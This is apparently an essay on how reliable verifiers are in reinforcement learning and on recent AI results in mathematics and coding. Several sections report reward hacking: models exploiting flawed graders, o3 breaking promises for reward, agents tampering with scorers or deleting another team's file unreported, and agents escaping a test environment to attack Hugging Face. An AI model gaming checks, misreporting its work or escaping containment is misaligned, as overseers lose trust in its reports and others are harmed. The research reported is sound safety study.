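Programs that match final answers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but the programs rejected 14% of all right answers. Hand-written rules can fail to match an angle of 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The programs also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

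The researchers then had a small language model recheck each rejected answer during RL. The model they were training averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% under the rules alone, though training took about a quarter longer. Training for longer with the rules alone did not close the gap, so the gain in this case came from the better verifier rather than from extra compute.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell by up to 29% when the number of tests was multiplied by 80. Tests for real software have the same weakness. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used formal specifications written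 for 500 software issues to check fixes by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input.

Adding tests catches more wrong fixes, but it can also cause correct ones to be rejected. Those 500 issues come from the benchmark *SWE-bench Verified*. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened its tests by writing plausible but wrong fixes and finding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed, or about 20%. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that for 53 of the 500 issues, the first version of the new tests required details of one particular solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

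A proof of correctness covers every input. De Moura (2026, *Lean*) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean language and proved the translated code correct. But someone has to state formally what "correct" means. When Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a correct specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually described only part of the required behaviour.

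### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean is also the proof checker behind most of the AI results in this field. Its core program, the kernel, checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but cannot check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0. A model can therefore prove that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

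Worse, a translator can accidentally write assumptions that contradict each other, and any conclusion can be proved from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from a problem about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The translation required that no number smaller than N be a period, but it didn't exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could satisfy the assumptions, and the theorem was trivially true.

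Automated checks of 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, but 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a defect. A model trained on defective problems can earn rewards without learning the intended mathematics.

Having another model read the statement doesn't reliably catch these defects. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of certain integrals. The theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, yet its translation back into ordinary language looked faithful. The project now replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

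Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean isn't the one readers care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, concludes that AI-written Lean code is valuable evidence but needs further tests. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the post's count for the results OpenAI released in October. Around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Mathematicians still have to check the parts of those 38 papers that the Lean code doesn't cover.

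A prover can also exploit the software around the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by RL, used a bug that made Lean report success without the usual kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Despite these failures, Lean is still the strictest verifier available, and it can judge proofs that have no final answer to compare. Its main drawback is that mathematics must first be translated into Lean, and automated translation still makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into Lean before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

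### Models as judges

A model can grade work that no program can, such as a proof in ordinary language or the clarity of code, but it is much easier to fool. Attackers have got model judges to approve an answer that was only a colon. On a standard mathematics test, one model judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones, according to Gupta and Joshi.

Models can learn to exploit these weaknesses during training, even without an attacker. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After RL against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Larger judges were not reliably safer. But developers can't simply replace model judges with fixed rules. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model judge matters most when answers are hard to check.

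### How problems run out

Even with a perfect verifier, a model can exhaust a set of problems, since it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. In GRPO, this follows from the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

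where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is (1 − 1) / ε = 0. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is (0 − 0) / ε = 0.

For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − *pᵏ* − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

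| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance of a useful group of 8 | Chance of a useful group of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Problems therefore become less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. When the model goes from solving a problem half the time to solving it 99% of the time, the share of eight-attempt groups that are useful falls from 99% to 8%. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of problems by using more compute to make more attempts at each one. On a problem the model solves 99% of the time, groups of 64 attempts take eight times as much compute as groups of eight and are useful about six times as often. But more attempts don't help with problems the model always or never solves, so developers have to find new ones.

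### Buying, writing and generating problems

Epoch AI warned in 2025 that RL could stall because developers might struggle to "find, write, or synthetically generate enough diverse problems". Developers can buy training environments (sets of tasks with the software to run and score them) or pay experts to write them. Frontier laboratories say little about what this costs. Even public datasets written by people have quality problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of graded mathematical reasoning, were wrong.

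Models can do much of the work of repairing and improving existing problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 coding tasks with exploitable tests, at a total cost of $3.60. In the system behind SWE-Proof, agents write a specification for a known fix, and the system checks that the fixed code satisfies it and the original buggy code does not. Other agents then try to write incorrect code that would pass. The system also compares its formal version of each fix with the real software on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

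All of this uses compute in place of expert labour. However, the system has to start from an issue that programmers have already found and fixed, so it makes existing problems more reliable without adding new ones. Leaving the tests entirely to a model is also risky. In one study in the survey, 62% of the tests a model wrote to repair coding tasks were defective and rejected the reference solution.

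A developer who generates problems automatically needs a way to find those of the right difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 generated problems is useful for the current model, and that the developer tests each problem by having the model try it eight times. Finding one useful problem then takes 160 attempts on average. If the model improves until only 1 in 200 is useful, it takes 1,600. A developer with enough chips can keep this up for a long time, provided that the generator keeps producing different kinds of problems and there is a way to check the answers.

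Reliable answers are harder to get than problems. The easiest approach is to let the model label its own problems by treating its most common answer as correct. This can work at first. In one experiment, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched each other and so most earned no reward even when the label was wrong. On small problem sets, such training raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13% to 40%. At larger scale it broke down. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the reward the model earned kept rising. The model was giving the same wrong answers more consistently, and further training would have made this worse.

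A little independent checking prevents most of the damage. When researchers accepted the majority answer only if a Lean proof supported it, three models scored about as well across nine benchmarks as they did with true answers. In one case, the averages were 35.4% and 35.6%. In another study, getting correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse, but only when those problems were chosen carefully. In formal mathematics, where the checker doesn't depend on the model, more compute can therefore make up for much of the shortage by generating problems. In ordinary coding, generating problems still leaves a shortage of specifications and good tests.

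Compute can also help with checking. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes how mathematicians tested their formal assumptions, which they feared might be false or contradictory. They had an agent running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, spend several hours trying to derive a result stronger than they believed possible. The agent failed, which was reassuring, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources they relied on. The team then proved results from their sources in Lean, one source at a time, instead of assuming them.

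### Errors that more training makes worse

Whether more compute helps with a bad verifier depends on the kind of error. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, purely at random. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference that the model learns from is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, *J* is 0.7, and in the simplest theory the model learns about 70% as fast. Longer training can make up for the slower learning. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But the theory has exceptions: a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

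Verifier errors have a different effect when a model can learn to trigger them, because extra compute then reinforces the wrong behavior. When researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Reward can rise throughout such a run because the model triggers the error more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls rising reward alongside falling performance the signature of reward hacking.

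Verifier flaws do the most harm on hard problems, which developers need as models improve. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and seven fail while one passes only by fooling the verifier. The GRPO formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. If that attempt had failed too, all eight would have received the same score and the model would have learned nothing from them. Using many problems with the same flaw doesn't reduce the harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased the more widely a shortcut applied, but this effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

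In a related finding, more RL made the behaviour of OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, depend more on what it believed would earn a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of o3 saved during RL, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding either finished tasks or honesty. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

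### What the cheating rates show

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range, from which these are examples:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
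| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

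The spread in cheating rates makes it unlikely that compute alone determines how much a model cheats. The rates for two of Google's models differ almost eightfold, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Some developers have evidently found training methods, safeguards or better environments that others lack or haven't applied to every model. A company that scaled up RL without them could get a more capable model that does the intended task less often.

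But Gray Swan doesn't report how much compute each model used, so the figures can't show whether cheating would rise with compute if all else stayed the same. They are also imprecise, because each variant of a scenario ran only five times. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The scores describe released models, whereas the o3 study looked at a model before safety training. So a developer can have a low score in December even if cheating wasted much of its RL compute earlier in the year.

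AISI has also warned that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI uses another model to find cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Large teams of agents add to the problem because they can share what they find. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

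### Work that is hard to check

If skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work, a shortage of verifiers elsewhere matters much less. The best-known case for this is the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown said they had deliberately used general methods. Their model wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of the formal language Lean, because far more problems can be reasoned about informally than can be formalized.

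Wei had been working on a new RL technique, and the team first got excited when they saw progress on tasks that were hard to verify. They combined the technique with longer reasoning, up to around 100 minutes, and with several agents working in parallel. Three people did the final work in about two months, though they relied on OpenAI's existing systems. The model couldn't solve the last problem despite using a great deal of compute, and it gave no answer instead of inventing a proof.

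Three former medallists graded each finished proof and had to agree. Grading this way is far too slow for RL, in which a model makes thousands of attempts, so an automatic judge presumably supplied the training rewards. The result shows that a laboratory can improve a model on proofs that no simple program can check. It is weaker evidence about writing novels or running companies, because experts seldom agree on a novel as closely as they do on whether an Olympiad proof is right.

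Brown also described a limit that more chips may not remove. If a model thinks about a problem for 1,500 hours, or about two months, testing it takes just as long. A laboratory can run many such tests at once, but it must still wait to learn whether a change to the model worked.

Later evidence is mixed. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used RL to train a model to propose AI research ideas, which the system then ran and scored. In one environment, the average accuracy the ideas achieved rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training. But the best idea in each round did not clearly improve, and the model's reasoning became shorter. A higher average would be a success for most products, but in research one breakthrough can make up for many bad ideas.

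Developers can also extend RL to open-ended work with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger ones. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points. The rise was similar for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that a strong judge avoided this rise, but judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model had got better at meeting the criteria, but the criteria left out much of what made an answer good.

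Cheating can also spread between tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat in one small coding environment also cheated on other coding benchmarks. Amodei reports that Anthropic sees skills spread from checkable tasks to others. He may well be right, but there is little public evidence for it, and Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely changed scores in coding and science. For now, spending more on training in mathematics and code may not make a model excel at work that has no reliable verifier.

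## What compute bought in mathematics and coding

In two years, AI systems went from answering a quarter of a set of hard mathematics questions to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who expected reasoning models to become superhuman at mathematics were broadly right about the outcome. How much compute contributed is harder to say, because the companies changed the model, the amount of compute and the amount of human help at the same time, and disclosed only part of each.

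### From set questions to open problems

The first widely noticed jump came on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original problems with checkable answers. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, when the best earlier score was 2%, but gave no compute figure. McFadyen and colleagues later found that other models gained about 12 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute. At that rate, test-time compute alone would have had to grow about a hundredfold to produce o3's gain, so better training probably accounts for much of it.

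Scores kept rising. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that in autumn 2025 GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on the 50 hardest problems. By mid-2026 GPT-5.4 scored 47.6%, the highest result in the general table kept by LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

By then the more interesting results were on previously unsolved problems. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten of them, all found by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated proofs into Lean. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read this as up to $2,000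 for each problem, though OpenAI's wording suggests a total. He also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without getting a result.

The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month that OpenAI had also tried and failed to solve the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. The newsletter guessed that the model had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

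### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Five weeks later, a stronger model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes long and thin. The vortex spins faster and faster, but its total energy stays finite.

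OpenAI began on 1 September with a model that had been in training for only four days, which it considered significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It put copies of the model into groups that could exchange messages and run code, and assigned them all the open Millennium problems and a few easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, the version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

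Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The real figure is probably lower because some agents joined during the run. The amount of text they wrote, about 130 billion tokens, is a firmer number.

OpenAI's executives told reporters that the Navier–Stokes solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Two outside estimates are consistent with that. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, with Navier–Stokes accounting for $6.5 million. Binder estimates that this one problem cost $2.7 million and took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a fifth of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

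OpenAI's staff guided the work during those 88 hours, telling some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. After the Euler result, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others, including the group that succeeded.

How much of the mathematics came from people is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same questions and had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Their method built on earlier work by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI, which then used its model to finish the work. OpenAI's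 Sébastien Bubeck denied the allegation. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, as the magazine also reported.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. The company cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that it launched the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

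Compute produced both the idea and its execution if OpenAI is right, but only the execution if Buckmaster is right that people supplied the idea. Carrying out the idea in four days would still be remarkable. In either case, the compute was directed to this work because of news from people.

### One prompt per problem

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers with results on 372 of some 4,000 open problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which any subscriber can use.

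The model made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%, which shows how much such rates depend on who picks the problems. Another 27% of the 372 results settle special cases of the original question. Ninety of the problems appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems, although AI systems compiled that list.

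About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Some results depend on others in the same release. For instance, the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two new theorems that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed at the time. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the model had little help with the rest.

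Binder's estimates show how far apart the two efforts were. They are highly uncertain, because the companies publish little that he could use.

| Task | Problems with data | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a typical open problem | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Writing a solution in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | $2.7 million |

If an H100 generates text at 5% to 20% of its peak speed, it could compute a typical solution in two to six days. The Navier–Stokes problem would take the same chip one to four centuries. Formal checking took more than eight times as much compute as finding the typical solution, so a laboratory that wants certainty has to spend most of its compute on checking.

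The Navier–Stokes result suggests that more test-time compute helps solve harder problems. The same internal model solved hundreds of other problems with a few hours of reasoning each, but on this one it used about 24,000 times as much compute as a typical solution takes. Most of that compute went to many agents that explored different approaches and shared what they found. OpenAI has not said whether it also tried the problem with one agent and one prompt, so it is unclear how much of the extra compute was necessary.

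The October results point to the trained model instead. Mathematicians and hobbyists had long been able to buy three hours of ChatGPT Pro and had been trying it on open problems, but they didn't have this model. Compute is still part of the explanation, because training a better model takes compute too. The remaining question is how the model got better, and OpenAI has disclosed neither the training compute nor the changes in method.

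One result in the October release doesn't fit this description. The model proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver beside the line where the real part is 1. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of compute. The release's most celebrated theorem may therefore belong with the Navier–Stokes result among those that used much more compute.

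### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the much stronger claim that all of those zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's 7/8 result followed in October. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis.

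Alpöge contributed more than the people who wrote OpenAI's October prompts. He had thought about the problem since his student days. By his account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the search began with an easier version of the problem, he then steered it towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. He has published no figure for tokens, agents or cost, so the year's most famous result can't be placed on any compute curve.

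The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read it. A day after the announcement, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it, according to *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026). Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). By contrast, human experts unpacked OpenAI's 7/8 result within two weeks, according to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

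### A test with a fixed budget

None of these results came from an experiment. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints, from a 2026 lecture, that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used. Tao also complained that outsiders can't tell how much skilled users steered the model, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody runs different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them.

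One benchmark tests models on 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of compute, 72 hours and no human help, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

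Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more money and more attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every problem that it solved at least once:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model always solves the two problems from the benchmark run. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so the larger budget per attempt mattered, not just the number of attempts. On most of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solution. This looks a lot like the case Rybin thought most likely, in which a model reliably solves a few problems and almost never solves the rest.

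The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each solved problem. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost around $67,000 each. Total spending rose about elevenfold, while the number of solved problems rose from two to five. Epoch AI didn't vary the budget systematically, and it changed the agent's set-up between attempts, so these figures give only a rough indication of how results on open problems improve with test-time compute.

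Changing the model had a bigger effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them at once in OpenAI's October release. If each solution in that release cost $100 to $1,000, as Leech and colleagues estimate for the average result, OpenAI's internal model solved many more problems than GPT-6 Astra at a similar cost per solution.

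The comparison somewhat favours the internal model, because GPT-6 Astra's $300 also had to cover writing its proofs in Lean. Formalisation can be expensive. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture fills 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model might find an argument for $100 and then use up the rest of the budget formalising it. Still, GPT-6 Astra gained only three problems from a budget large enough to cover a good deal of formalisation. On this evidence, improving the model helped more than increasing the budget, at least for budgets of hundreds or thousands of dollars per problem, though nobody has tried spending millions on each of the 68 problems.

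### Counting the resolved problems

Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, also posted on LessWrong in December, tries to measure how widely AI has advanced, which single results can't show. He used zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. He then counted how many had been solved and compared the rate with that of the preceding half-century.

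| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were solved in about six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. The rate rose about as much for obscure problems as for well-known ones, except in the top ten, where luck or extra effort may have played a part. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade, so AI was not mainly solving problems that needed only a single counterexample.

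The ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which isn't the same as its depth. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. A few of the proofs may turn out to be wrong, but Binder is right that this would hardly matter, because the total is so far above the old record.

If training compute grows about fourfold a year, it only doubles in six months, while the rate of solutions rose about fiftyfold, so solutions can't have grown simply in proportion to training compute. There was probably a threshold effect, in which many problems needed roughly the same level of ability and became solvable together when models reached it. Greater attention to the problems probably contributed too, since OpenAI alone went from ten published solutions in August to a list of 4,000 targets by October. A threshold is compatible with the argument from reasoning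 models, but it makes the date of an advance hard to predict from a compute trend, because the trend doesn't show where the threshold lies.

### Software and code-breaking

In programming, METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a common measure. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

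In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. Even the lower bound of 6 hours would mean that horizons had doubled in under five months instead of seven. The same tasks would produce even less precise estimates for the stronger models released since then.

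These horizons don't isolate the effect of compute any better than the mathematical results do, because each new model also comes with new training methods and environments. They don't establish superhuman ability either, because a model with a horizon of 14.5 hours fails at half of the two-day jobs that a competent engineer can finish.

Two results in cryptography came with more detail. In late July Anthropic used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Willison noted that the prompts told the model to stop looking for easy finds. In September agents helped to break the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which are products of two large primes. Factoring them is a standard test of the security of RSA, a widely used encryption method. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the record had stood at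 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's agent Devin on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September. Anyone can check such a result by multiplying the two primes.

Factoring sounds like the purest case of compute as the bottleneck. For the best known method, the work needed to factor a number n grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

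By this formula, 896 bits take about seven times as much work as 829. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, chips that AI companies own in great numbers, and ran it on idle machines, but they discovered no new method. The chips and the mathematics already existed, and only the engineering work to combine them was missing. In the marginal sense, then, labour was the bottleneck, and AI removed it by supplying labour cheaply. Once the software worked, the size of the next record depended on compute again.

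### What is superhuman now

The October results show that AI has passed Barnett's standard for open problems that people have already posed, and the fixed-budget test supports the same conclusion. Before this year, all mathematicians together resolved about 1% of Binder's top 300 problems per year, or less than 0.1% in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's problems in at most three days each. The problem sets differ, but the gap is very large.

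The cost is also competitive with that of human research. Binder estimates that one human research paper takes 0.37 years of full-time work, which costs a university considerably more than GPT-6 Astra's $10,000 per solution. The comparison is less clear for Navier–Stokes, which cost several million dollars. That is a lot for a mathematics department, but generations of mathematicians had worked on the problem without success.

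This comparison favours AI, because an open problem is by definition one that people have failed to solve. The First Proof project favours people, because its organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and already solved, without publishing the proofs. They gave the problems to four AI systems and had expert referees grade the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. AI is therefore ahead of people on problems that have resisted them for decades, but has not been shown to match every specialist on problems from that specialist's own research. The 250,000 pages that Alpöge gave up on suggest that AI is further behind at explaining proofs.

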